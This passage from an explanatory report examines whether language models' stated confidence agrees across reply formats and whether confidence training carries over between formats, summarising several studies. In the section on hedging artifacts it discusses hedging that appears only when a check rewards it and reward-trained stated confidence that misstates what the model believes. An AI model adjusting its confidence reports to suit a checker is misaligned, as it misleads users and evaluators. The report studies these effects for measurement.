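where $t$ is the stable part of a report and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The reliability of a format is the share of the variance in its reports that comes from the stable part:

$$\lambda_A = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(t_A)}{\mathrm{Var}(r_A)}.$$

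If the noise in each format is unrelated to the stable parts and to the noise in the other format, it adds nothing to the covariance of the reports. It does increase their variances, so the correlation becomes

$$\mathrm{corr}(r_A, r_B) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(t_A, t_B)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(r_A)\,\mathrm{Var}(r_B)}} = \mathrm{corr}(t_A, t_B)\,\sqrt{\lambda_A \lambda_B}.$$

The correlation between the stable parts can't exceed 1, so the observed correlation can't exceed $\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}$. With illustrative reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, this ceiling is $\sqrt{0.42}$, or about 0.65. Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling estimates what the correlation would be without noise. The correlation of 0.126 between numbers and labels in the small Qwen2.5 models would become 0.126/0.65, or about 0.19.

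Noise alone could explain a correlation of 0.126 only if the two reliabilities multiplied to 0.016, for example if both were 0.126. A second request in the same format would then give a number almost unrelated to the first. But the ceiling makes the threshold of 0.60 set by Ghosh and colleagues stricter than it looks. With reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, two formats would reach 0.60 only if their stable parts correlated at 0.93 or more.

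Testers can estimate reliability by asking for the same report twice in separate conversations. This is easier with models than with people, who may remember their first answer. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a model starts each new conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts.

The correction works poorly when reports bunch near the top of the scale:

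- Errors near 100% can go only one way, so the noise depends on the credence, which the formula assumes it doesn't.
- Reliability depends on how much the credences vary, so a reliability measured on one set of questions can't correct a correlation from another.
- Small errors in a very low reliability make the corrected value meaningless. If both estimates are 0.05, an observed correlation of 0.10 becomes an impossible 2.
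- A model that always writes 95 for credences of both 0.93 and 0.96 is perfectly repeatable on those questions, so the correction can't recover the difference it has rounded away.

The formula is also exact only for Pearson correlations, and the 0.126 is a pooled Spearman correlation. Pooling can inflate reliability as well as correlation. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, average confidence ranged from 62.4 to 88.3 out of 100 across six models, so a reliability calculated from pooled data like these would partly reflect differences in the models' usual confidence.

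### What coarse formats leave out

Labels and yes/no answers lose information even without noise. The table shows how an honest speaker might express credences about six canals. The speaker rounds percentages to the nearest five, uses thresholds of 0.90, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.15 to choose among five labels, and says "yes" when the credence is above 0.50.

| Canal | Credence | Percentage | Label | Yes/no |
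|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panama | 0.97 | 95% | certain | yes |
| Suez | 0.92 | 90% | certain | yes |
| Kiel | 0.88 | 90% | fairly confident | yes |
| Erie | 0.74 | 75% | fairly confident | yes |
| Manchester | 0.56 | 55% | somewhat unsure | yes |
| Corinth | 0.30 | 30% | mostly guessing | no |

Six canals make 15 pairs. The percentages rank one canal above the other in 14 of them, the labels in 13 and the yes/no answers in only 5. The Spearman correlation is 0.93 between percentages and labels and 0.66 between percentages and yes/no answers, although the speaker is completely consistent. If all six credences were above 0.90, every label would be "certain" and every answer "yes", so their correlations with the percentages would be undefined because neither would vary.

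Coarse formats produce ties but never reverse a pair, as long as the speaker keeps the same thresholds. A tester can therefore count the pairs that two formats order the same way, $C$, and the pairs that they order in opposite ways, $D$, and leave out ties. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma,

$$\gamma = \frac{C-D}{C+D},$$

is 1 for every two formats in the table. A model that labels Suez "certain" and Kiel "somewhat unsure" but gives Kiel the higher percentage has reversed a pair, and lost detail can't explain that.

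Neither lost detail nor independent noise should make the true correlation negative. The correlation of −0.069 between numbers and answer-or-pass decisions in the Qwen2.5 models therefore needs another explanation. It could come from pooling the models, if those that gave the highest numbers also passed most often.

Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel" from a model's internal confidence to the user, meaning that many internal states produce the same report. They also ran a small test of whether finer reports are more useful. GPT-4.1 nano answered each question 16 times, and the researchers combined the answers by vote. Accuracy was 73.1% with equal votes, 75.3% with votes weighted by one of three confidence labels, and 78.3% with votes weighted by confidence scores from 0 to 10. Each method had its own prompt, so some of the gain may have come from better answers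 rather than finer confidence reports.

### When the format changes the question

An honest speaker's actual confidence can differ between formats if one of them provides evidence. Listed options, for example, rule out other answers, so the speaker can be much more confident with options than without.

A proposed answer can also be evidence. Suppose a person gives 1893 a credence of 0.30 as the opening year of the Corinth Canal. A tester then asks whether the canal opened in 1893. The person knows that the tester proposes the right year half the time and otherwise picks one of ten plausible wrong years at random. The tester would propose 1893 with probability 0.50 if it were right and 0.05 if it were wrong, so by Bayes' rule the person's credence should become

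$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.50}{0.30 \times 0.50 + 0.70 \times 0.05} = 0.81.$$

If the tester only repeats an answer the person has already given, the proposal contains no such evidence, and the credence should stay at 0.30.

A proposed answer can draw attention to one possibility. Someone asked only about 1893 may look for reasons in its favour and never think of 1882 or 1888. If the same thing happens with each year in turn, the separate credences can add up to more than 100%, which breaks the rules of probability even though each credence is sincere. This may partly explain why models' separate ratings of four options summed to as much as 315%, although a sum that high means an average confidence of nearly 80% per option.

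A decision to answer or pass depends on values as well as credence. If a right answer earns one point and the speaker treats a wrong answer as a loss of $L$ points, answering is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

Ghosh and colleagues' scoring sets the threshold for answering at 67% confidence. A cautious speaker who treats a mistake as nine times as bad as a right answer is good would have a threshold of 90%, and so could honestly report 85% confidence and then pass.

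Researchers can use money to give people a real stake in their answers. They can offer a choice between a dollar if one claim is true and a dollar if another is, or pay according to a scoring rule that gives the highest expected payment for an honest probability. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that these methods fail for language models, which can't receive the money and might not care about it if they could. Offering points in a prompt has the same problem.

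### If there is no stable credence

A model may have no stable credence to report. It may instead form a degree of confidence only when asked, with the result depending on the wording of the question. If so, disagreement between formats would not be evidence of dishonesty, because the model would have no underlying credence to misrepresent.

Herrmann and Levinstein treat belief in language models as a matter of degree. They propose four criteria for counting an internal representation of truth as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity (it works the same way across subjects), and use (the model relies on it when producing output). They accept that models may have no such representation, and think it would then probably not be very useful to say that models have beliefs. By these standards, inconsistent reports are weak evidence against belief, since a model could have a coherent internal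 representation and use it in some formats but not others.

The view also doesn't imply that reports should be unrelated. In Hansson and colleagues' explanation, people don't need a stored credence about Burma's population, because they can work one out from whichever countries they remember. Suppose a speaker recalls $n$ relevant examples each time and reports the share that support the answer. If $p$ is the share of supporting examples in the whole of the speaker's memory, and it varies across questions with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, then two reports based on independent samples have a correlation of

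$$\frac{0.04}{0.04 + 0.21/n}.$$

The 0.04 is the variance of $p$ across questions, and $0.21/n$ is the average variance from sampling. With four examples per report, the correlation is 0.43. With one, it is 0.16, which is close to the observed 0.126. A sincere speaker with stable knowledge could therefore show very low agreement between reports, but only if each report used very little of that knowledge.

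Asking for each report several times can distinguish this explanation from a difference between formats. If the speaker draws a new sample for every report, two percentages for the same answer should differ about as much as a percentage and a label. If repeated percentages closely match each other, and so do repeated labels, but the two formats still differ, sampling can't be the cause. The speaker answers consistently within each format, but the reports in at least one format depend on something other than a shared credence.

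Ghosh and colleagues conclude from their low correlations that stated confidence is not a stable property of a model that a single number can describe. That is reasonable for the reports of the small models they tested, but the models might still have stable credences. Larger models' labels and numbers correlated at up to 0.51, and confidence rankings often put right answers above wrong ones, so at least some reports depend on information that persists from one question to the next.

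## Does training a model to report confidence in one format carry over to others?

One way to test whether two formats draw on the same information is to train a model to report its confidence more accurately in one format and check whether its reports in the other improve too. Results so far are mixed. Training a model to give better numeric ratings did little to improve its choices between questions, but in another study, nearly all the improvement in numeric reports carried over to the labels "high", "medium" and "low".

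### How to make a training target

Steyvers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, which means they trained them further on examples of the replies they wanted. Nobody knows the correct confidence for a single answer, so the researchers had to construct it. They sampled ten answers to each question and measured consistency, the share that matched the most common answer. They then calculated how often the most common answer was right among all questions in the dataset with that consistency. If $s$ is the consistency and $a(s)$ this accuracy, the target is

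$$\hat{c} = a(s) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a random number between −0.05 and 0.05.

In the paper's example, eight of the ten answers to an MMLU-Pro question agree, but answers with that level of agreement are right only 35% of the time. If the random number added to this accuracy is 0.02, the target is 0.37, and the model learns to write "The answer is C and my confidence score is 0.37."

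For the comparison task, the researchers paired questions that differed in consistency and trained the model to name the more consistent one. They also trained a version of each model on both tasks. The training targets for the two tasks come from the same samples, so they should rarely contradict each other.

The researchers also tested the effect of each part of the training target. When GPT-4.1-mini learned to report raw consistency instead of the matching accuracy, its calibration error on MMLU-Pro was 0.31 rather than 0.05, but its AUROC barely differed (0.65 and 0.68). When the target left out the random number, the model used 12 distinct values on TriviaQA instead of 81, with no measurable change in AUROC. Training can therefore change how high a model's confidence is and how finely it is graded, with almost no effect on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

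### Ratings and comparisons

On new questions from the training domains, rating training cut GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error by 0.57 on average and raised its AUROC by 0.17. The researchers had removed many questions that the model answered consistently, which left its accuracy at 21% on GSM8K and 30% on MMLU-Pro. With accuracy this low, lowering every rating by the same amount would have removed much of the calibration error, so only the rise in AUROC required the model to distinguish between questions.

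The next table covers three domains that were not in the training data. The comparison score is the share of pairs in which the model chose the question with the more consistent answers. The last three columns each show a version of GPT-4.1-mini trained differently.

| Measure and question set | Before training | Ratings only | Comparisons only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating AUROC, TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
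| Rating AUROC, MetaMedQA | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Rating AUROC, LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Comparison score, TruthfulQA | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Comparison score, MetaMedQA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Comparison score, LegalBench | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Each kind of training improved performance in its own format in all three domains, but not in the other format. Comparison training changed the rating AUROC by −0.02 on average (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.01) and left the calibration error unchanged. Rating training changed the comparison score by −0.02 (interval −0.04 to −0.01).

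Joint training did better than either kind alone. It raised the average comparison score to 0.73, versus 0.67 after comparison training alone, though about two thirds of that gain came from LegalBench. The jointly trained model was probably also trained on more examples, which may explain part of its advantage. In Llama, joint training improved ratings but not comparisons, which averaged 0.66, versus 0.69 after comparison training alone.

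### Two skills or one signal?

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that models learn rating and comparing as distinct routines, not as two expressions of one uncertainty signal. Their supplementary results make the separation look less complete. Comparison training raised GPT-4.1-mini's rating AUROC from 0.52 to 0.60 on MMLU-Pro, and from 0.53 to 0.55 and 0.75 to 0.78 on the other two question sets used in training. The MMLU-Pro gain was about half the gain from rating training, although the model had seen no numeric examples. After the same comparison training, however, Llama's rating AUROC rose on three of the six question sets and fell on the other three.

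The two tasks also differ in timing, since the model rates an answer after giving it but chooses between two questions before answering either. *ConfTuner* tested both orders with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to state its confidence as a percentage. The average AUROC was 0.674 when the confidence came after the answer and 0.643 when it came first. Learning to judge a finished answer may be of little help in judging a question the model hasn't answered yet.

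Even a complete lack of transfer wouldn't show that there are two signals. In the simple model of reporting, $r_f = g_f(c) + \varepsilon_f$, training on ratings could make the mapping $g_f$ more accurate and the noise $\varepsilon_f$ smaller for ratings without changing the credence $c$ or the mapping and noise for comparisons. Only the ratings would then improve, although both formats depend on the same credence.

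Some evidence suggests that confidence training mostly teaches models to use information they already have. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) examined Gemma 3 4B before any confidence training. The model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.554, while probes on its internal activations reached up to 0.837. The activations therefore contained much more information about correctness than the stated confidence did.

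*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that stated confidence and calibrated token confidence each helped predict whether a model would abstain, even after accounting for the other. This seems to favour several signals over one, but two noisy measurements of a single signal could produce the same result, because together they give a better estimate of it than either does alone.

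Intervening on a model's activations could distinguish between the two explanations. Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so the activations at a question and its answer can't depend on a request that comes later. Researchers could show a model two questions with its answers, and only then ask for either a rating or a comparison. They could then look for a direction in the activations at the Suez answer that predicts correctness, and shift the activations along it. If this raised the rating for Suez and also made the model choose Suez over Panama more often, both formats would depend on that signal. If it changed only the ratings, while a different direction changed only the choices, the case for distinct routines would be much stronger.

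Two copies of a model, one trained in each format, could rank questions in the same order even if they used different internal routines, because both would have learned from the same consistency scores. Matching rankings would therefore not be enough to show that the copies share a routine.

### From numbers to words

*ConfTuner* found much more transfer, between formats that are more alike. Its researchers trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set that often requires several steps of reasoning. Each model answered once and gave a number, and the training used only whether the answer was right. If $q_i$ is the probability the model gives to the number $i$ on a scale from 0 to $N$, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

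$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2.$$

Suppose a model divides its probability equally between 90 and 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.53. The average loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right.

The researchers then asked the trained models for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over HotpotQA and four other question sets.

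| Model | Numbers, before | Numbers, after | Labels, before | Labels, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.592 | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.651 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.616 | 0.686 | 0.552 | 0.629 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.522 | 0.681 | 0.519 | 0.664 |

The labels improved by 0.08, 0.08 and 0.15, almost exactly as much as the numbers. But the prompt defined "high" as 66% to 100%, "medium" as 33% to 66% and "low" as 0% to 33%, so a model could work out a percentage, as it had learned to do, and then pick the matching label. The labels are therefore a coarse version of the trained format, and their improvement doesn't show that the model would use ordinary hedges any better.

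In a smaller test that comes closer to ordinary hedging, the researchers asked the Llama model to express its uncertainty while answering, without supplying a scale, and had GPT-4o convert the wording to percentages. The AUROC of the hedges rose from 0.624 before training to 0.682 after, with gains on all five question sets, although half of the average gain came from GSM8K. Calibration error fell from 0.191 to 0.148. GPT-4o may give higher percentages to claims it would itself rate as true, which could raise both AUROC figures but is less likely to explain the difference between them. This is the best evidence so far that training on numerical confidence can also improve verbal hedges, though it comes from one model and one judge.

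The same study tested LACIE, which trains a model to sound confident when it is right and unconfident when it is wrong. Its benefits did not carry over reliably. LACIE raised the AUROC for stated numbers in all three models but lowered it for the three labels in two of them. In Llama, the AUROC for labels fell from 0.572 to 0.513, barely above chance. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K was 69% when it gave numbers but 35% when it gave labels, so some of the damage may have been to its answers and not just to its confidence reports.

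Transfer may depend on whether the model can convert the trained report directly into the new format. It can turn a report into a label in one step, but to compare two questions it must judge both and hold both judgments at once. The amount of training may also matter. Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini for ten passes through their training set, while *ConfTuner* used two or three. Longer training on one reply format could make the skill more specific to that format. A study that trained the same model in the same way and then tested labels, free hedges and comparisons could distinguish between these explanations.

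### A training set without doubt

Cacioli's study of Gemma 3 4B shows that confidence training can easily fail even in the trained format. The study used ten sampled answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. The target confidence for each question depended on how many of the ten answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all. Before starting, Cacioli published a plan to train only on questions where the most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn to repeat mistakes.

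This filter left 1,107 questions, nearly all with a target of 95%. The model could meet those targets by writing 95% for every question. After training, its AUROC had fallen from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57% to 50%.

In a follow-up that was not part of the published plan, Cacioli repeated the training without the filter, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model, trained on the same targets randomly reassigned to different questions, stayed at chance, so learning to write percentages doesn't alone explain the gain. But the successful model almost always reported either 5% or 95% confidence. Answers it rated 5% were right 22% of the time and answers it rated 95% were right 77% of the time, which implies a calibration error of about 0.18.

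The model's confidence reports also improved on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which were not in the training data, with AUROC rising from 0.535 to 0.616. This is transfer only to a new form of question, since the model still reported its confidence as a percentage. Its accuracy and style of reply changed at the same time, so better confidence reporting may not account for the whole increase. The study did not test whether the model's hedges, comparisons or yes/no judgments changed.

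### Rewards for honest numbers

More recent training methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many replies and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, studied rewards such as

$$R = z - (c - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. A wrong answer at 0.95 earns about −0.90, and a wrong answer at 0.10 earns −0.01.

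This reward favours honest numbers, but the model learns only from numbers that it actually writes. Wang and colleagues show that the push towards or away from a given number is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model writes it, $u_i$ is its expected reward and $J$ is the average expected reward over all the numbers the model might write. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model writes either 0.95 or 0.40. If it writes 0.40 only 1% of the time, the push towards 0.40 is 0.003. If it writes 0.40 half the time, the push is 0.076, about 25 times as strong. A model that starts out writing 0.95 after everything therefore learns very slowly to write anything else.

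The same reasoning suggests why such training might not carry over to other formats. If every rewarded reply ends in a percentage, the model never writes "probably" in that place, so the reward can affect its use of "probably" only indirectly, by changing parameters that both formats share.

To make the reward more effective, Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on a wide range of confidence targets. The training data covered mathematics, and on benchmarks in other subjects, Qwen3-8B's calibration error after reinforcement learning was 0.182 with this step and 0.312 without it. The method also worked with three verbal labels and with whole numbers from 0 to 9, but the researchers trained a separate model for each format, so these results don't test transfer. They also report better calibration for token probabilities and for agreement among sampled answers, neither of which the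 reward targets. This could indicate transfer, but a better average doesn't show that these measures agree with the stated percentages on individual questions.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to express confidence only in numbers, rewarding it for scores that matched the consistency of its sampled answers. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then rewrote each reply with hedges chosen to fit the scores. On a faithfulness scale from 0 to 1, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.84 with numbers and 0.82 after the rewriting. The close match comes from the conversion between scores and hedges, so it doesn't show whether the trained model would choose suitable hedges itself.

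The reward also gave extra weight to some replies that were already more faithful than average, especially those where the model accurately predicted how faithful its own scores were. Across ten question sets, Qwen3-8B's average faithfulness was 0.83 with this addition and 0.51 without it. Llama's was 0.84 with it and 0.77 without. As in GPT-4.1-mini's joint training, the models did better at one kind of self-judgment when training also covered a second.

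### Calibrated numbers and unchanged words

*MetaFaith* (Liu et al.) reports that existing calibration methods can make a model's wording less faithful to its confidence. Four models tested on four question sets scored between 0.51 and 0.62 for faithfulness when given a simple instruction to hedge. The scores fell to between 0.10 and 0.17 with SAR, which estimates uncertainty from the most relevant tokens, and to between 0.17 and 0.29 with FaR, a prompt that has the model list facts and reflect before giving its confidence. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's probabilities with a single number, raised the score in eight of the 16 cases and lowered it in five.

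These results provide little evidence about confidence training because they exclude methods based on fine-tuning. The SAR scores are also suspiciously low. If an evaluation included all levels of confidence equally, even the worst possible wording would have an average gap of 0.75, and so a score of about 0.25. The confidence values must therefore have been concentrated at the end of the scale opposite to the wording. The way SAR's estimates were scaled could cause this without any change in how the models wrote.

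Still, training that succeeds in one format can easily make it disagree with others. Before rating training, GPT-4.1-mini's average stated confidence on the selected GSM8K questions was about 0.95, and its accuracy was 0.21. Afterwards its calibration error was only 0.04, so its average confidence must have been between about 0.17 and 0.25. Steyvers and colleagues did not test the model's hedging words. If those stayed the same, the model would write "The answer is 99" without any hedge and rate that answer at 0.2.

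The low number would be the accurate report, and it would conflict with the confident wording because training had made the model's numerical reports more honest without changing its habit of sounding confident. A tester who saw only the trained model might instead suspect that the low number was insincere, because it didn't match the wording.

Conversely, a company might train its chatbot to hedge well in ordinary replies but never train it to give percentages. The chatbot's wording could then become more cautious while its percentages stayed near 95%. To interpret such a gap, a tester needs to know which formats the training included and, ideally, to have results for each format from before and after training.

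Developers could test for carryover by leaving one format out of training. For example, they could train a model on percentages and comparisons, then check whether its unprompted hedges better distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An improvement in the untrained format would be harder to attribute to practice with a particular kind of reply.

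## Does hedging in only some formats mark a trained artifact?

Training in one format can leave the others unchanged, so a model may write "it probably opened in 1869" and then rate its confidence in that answer at 97%. The "probably" looks like a trained habit of expression.

The argument for this reading is that a model's doubt is about the question, so it should appear in every format. A model with a credence of 0.60 that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 should write a percentage near 60, give "True" a probability near 0.60, and rank Suez below canals whose opening dates it is surer of. On this argument, if the model expresses doubt only in prose, the doubt must come from the prose format.

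Hedging in only some formats is evidence of a trained artifact only if the other formats can express doubt, and a percentage that is always close to 95 can't. The inference also assumes that the firm reports are the accurate ones, but a mismatch doesn't show which report is wrong. If a model's prose answer includes "probably" and its stated confidence is 97%, the 97% could be the trained habit and "probably" the accurate report.

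A numerical confidence rating can also be a misleading hedge. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B to answer questions and state its confidence. In some training runs, under three different reward schemes, the model's average confidence settled at about 10% for hundreds of steps while its accuracy rose. The model also wrote short analyses of its confidence, and these often sounded sure of answers it rated 10 out of 100. The paper attributes the low ratings to training that got stuck at a poor solution. A tester who trusted the ratings would have mistaken the confident prose for the artifact.

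### Four explanations and their predictions

A hedge that appears in only some formats could be measurement noise, a manner of speaking learned in training, a response to a check that rewards hedging, or real doubt that only those formats elicit. The table shows what each explanation predicts when the hedge is in the model's wording.

| Explanation | Words | Percentage | Answer options | Yes/no | Ranking |
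|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement noise | Hedge comes and goes on repeated requests | Scatters around the credence | Leading option changes only in close cases | Reply flips only near the threshold | Order changes only between close questions |
| Trained manner of speaking | Hedges on easy and hard questions alike | Follows the credence | Follow the credence | Follows the credence | Hedged questions rank no lower than others |
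| Hedging that a check rewards | Hedges if the check covers wording | Moderate if the check covers numbers | Firm, unless the check covers them | Firm, unless the check covers it | Still informative, unless the check covers it |
| Real doubt that only wording draws out | Hedges mostly on answers that are wrong | Stays near its maximum | Firm if the list rules out the alternatives | "Yes" to nearly everything | Hedged questions rank lower, if ranking also draws out the doubt |

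Repeating each request helps show whether a mismatch between formats is noise. If "probably" appears in half of ten answers to the same question and the stated percentage barely changes, a single mismatch between the two is weak evidence of a trained artifact.

Checking answers against an answer key helps separate habitual hedging from real doubt. A habit unrelated to correctness would produce hedges at the same rate in right and wrong answers, but *Wrong with Confidence* found unprompted hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Such a habit could explain at most 11.1 of the 24.7 percentage points, so at least 13.6 points, or 55% of the hedges in wrong answers, reflect something that tracks error. This estimate would be too high if models habitually hedge on difficult topics, where they also make more mistakes.

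Rewarded hedging is the hardest to isolate because a trained manner of speaking usually comes from a reward too. After training, rewarded hedging differs from a manner of speaking only if it depends on signs that someone is checking. A tester could state in the prompt that hedged answers score zero and see whether the hedges disappear, but a model that was just following instructions would also drop them.

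In tests by Ghosh and colleagues, small Qwen2.5 models passed on about a quarter of the questions for which they had stated at least 90% confidence, so their caution appeared in the answer-or-pass format but not in their stated confidence. This could be real doubt that a percentage near its maximum failed to show, or a general tendency to pass when the prompt mentions a penalty, and the two can be hard to tell apart. If it was doubt, the models should have passed more often on questions they had answered wrongly.

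### What a mismatch is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a mismatch should change a tester's mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tester starts with a 30% belief that a model's hedges are trained artifacts. A model with this habit would show some mismatch between formats 95% of the time. An honest model would show one 80% of the time, because noise and coarse scales make even honest reports differ. After seeing a mismatch, the tester's belief should be

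$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.95}{0.30 \times 0.95 + 0.70 \times 0.80} = 0.34.$$

The belief barely rises because both kinds of model usually produce a mismatch.

A more specific pattern is worth more. Suppose the model hedges in prose, states 97%, chooses its option firmly and ranks the question among those it is surest of. If a model with the habit shows this pattern 40% of the time and an honest model only 5% of the time, the belief becomes

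$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.40}{0.30 \times 0.40 + 0.70 \times 0.05} = 0.77.$$

Much of this evidence comes from the ranking. Without it, an honest model could easily match the pattern, since the percentage it states may always be high and a list of options may exclude the answers that made it uncertain. If the first three parts of the pattern occur together in 45% of models with the habit and 20% of honest models, they raise the probability that a model has the habit only to 49%. A high rank is harder to explain in an honest model, because a format that forces a choice has no maximum where responses can cluster.

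The result also depends on the starting belief. If that belief were 10% instead of 30%, the full pattern would raise it to only 47%. The tester also cannot apply the rule again for each of fifty questions as if they were independent, because a single quirk, such as a prompt that invites caveats, could produce the same pattern on all fifty.

### When wording changes and knowledge doesn't

Training can produce confidence reports that don't follow a model's credence. Cacioli's control model memorised shuffled confidence targets as well as another model memorised the real ones, but its confidence stayed at chance on new questions.

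Training can also make a model's stated confidence follow its credence more closely. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model rewarded for giving honest confidence numbers expressed uncertainty more often when it was wrong. An analysis of its activations suggested that the doubt was present before training and that training mainly changed how the model turned it into a number.

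A few words in the prompt can change a model's reported confidence without any training. Zhang and colleagues added a remark before the questions in eight classification tasks. Some remarks criticised the model's last answer, some praised it, and some were irrelevant, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster. A separate version of the prompt told the model to make its confidence reflect its token probabilities. The table shows averages over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

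| Added text | Stated confidence, 0 to 10 | Correlation with option probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.266 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.146 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.130 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.178 |
| Request to reflect token probabilities | 8.40 | 0.223 |

Even criticism raised stated confidence, which an honest reassessment would be unlikely to do. The increases were small, at most 0.38 on the ten-point scale, but praise and criticism roughly halved the correlation between stated confidence and option probability. The request to reflect token probabilities had no statistically significant effect on either measure.

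These results don't fully establish that the models' expressed confidence changed while their credence stayed the same, because they don't include the average option probability under each remark. The models also appear to be base models, without instruction tuning. If so, a habit learned from human ratings can't explain the effect, and a simpler explanation is that earlier text influences whatever a language model writes next.

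A model's wording can change much more across formats than its numerical confidence does. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a study posted on the forum LessWrong, gave 100 questions to GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Half had factual answers, such as who wrote Hamlet, and half asked for opinions, such as whether remote work is better than office work. Each model answered every question three times, once with the question alone, once with an invitation to add caveats, and once with a demand for a straight answer. GPT-4o mini then rated the hedging in all 900 responses from 0 (none) to 4 (avoids commitment).

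| Prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invites caveats | 0.81 | 2.38 |
| Question only | 0.07 | 1.59 |
| Demands a straight answer | 0.00 | 0.43 |

The large fall from 2.38 to 0.43 is partly due to the models following instructions, because the demanding prompt included the words "No maybes, no qualifiers". An honest person might also drop caveats if asked. Claude Haiku 4.5 once answered that eating meat is unethical, then added that leaving out the qualifiers had been misleading.

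The factual questions are better evidence that a model's wording can change when its knowledge doesn't. The models' knowledge of the boiling point of water surely stayed the same under all three prompts, yet inviting them to add caveats raised their average hedging score on factual questions from 0.07 to 0.81. Some of the added caveats were true, such as that the boiling point depends on air pressure, so a higher score doesn't always mean that a model expressed doubt about its answer.

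The ratings are rough. A human who checked 100 of them agreed exactly on 67 and within one point on 92. The study also didn't measure confidence in any other format, so it can't show whether the models' percentages changed along with their wording.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

A hedge that doesn't track correctness may still predict what the model does next. Kumaran found that stated confidence predicts a model's later decision to show or withhold an answer better than it predicts correctness. Its AUROC was 0.16 higher on average across all his tests. For token confidence, the average difference was close to zero.

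A model's stated confidence could predict which answers it withholds better than it predicts which answers are correct, even if that confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model withholds every answer it rates below 60%. Its ratings then predict its decisions perfectly, but they predict correctness imperfectly, because some answers rated 80% are wrong.

To test this possibility, Kumaran took the confidence labels of four models that don't reason before answering and removed the part that token confidence could predict. If the labels were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should predict nothing. Instead, it predicted the decision to withhold with a median AUROC of 0.64, while its AUROC for correctness was 0.49, or about chance. In the reverse test, the part of token confidence that the labels couldn't predict still predicted correctness with a median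 AUROC of 0.69 and the decision with 0.63.

The model's activations are consistent with this. Immediately after Gemma 4 31B answered, before it was asked to show or withhold the answer, a probe predicted its later decision with an AUROC of 0.94. A second probe predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Shifting the activations along the direction for stated confidence, after removing the part shared with token confidence, also changed how often the model withheld its answers.

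The test of the labels assumes that token confidence captures nearly all the evidence about correctness that the labels contain. That is reasonable for these four models, whose token confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than their labels did. It is less reasonable for models that reason before answering, because by the time they choose an option, its probability is often close to 1.

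Stated confidence also contains information that token probabilities lack. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that activations just after an answer explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence beyond what the answer's token probabilities explained. When a model states low confidence but makes a firm choice of option, the stated confidence may therefore be a reasonably accurate report of a weak tendency to stick with its answer, even though it would be misleading as an estimate of correctness.

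Kumaran suggests that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning may reward signals that regulate caution and style without tying them closely to correctness. His experiments don't test this, so the cause could be something else.

### Doubt that changes what a model does

Other evidence suggests that a model's confidence affects its behavior as well as its wording. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o first answered 1,000 four-option questions and got 63.7% right. Given the same questions and an option to abstain, it abstained on 56.6% of them. Its token confidence from the first round was the best predictor of abstention, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or the other predictors tested. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%.

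The researchers then computed the difference between Gemma 3 27B's average activations on 25 questions it answered correctly with confidence and 25 it answered correctly without confidence. They added or subtracted this difference while the model read new questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without any intervention, 66.5% at the low-confidence extreme, and 7.0% at the high-confidence extreme. As it answered more questions, its accuracy on those it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

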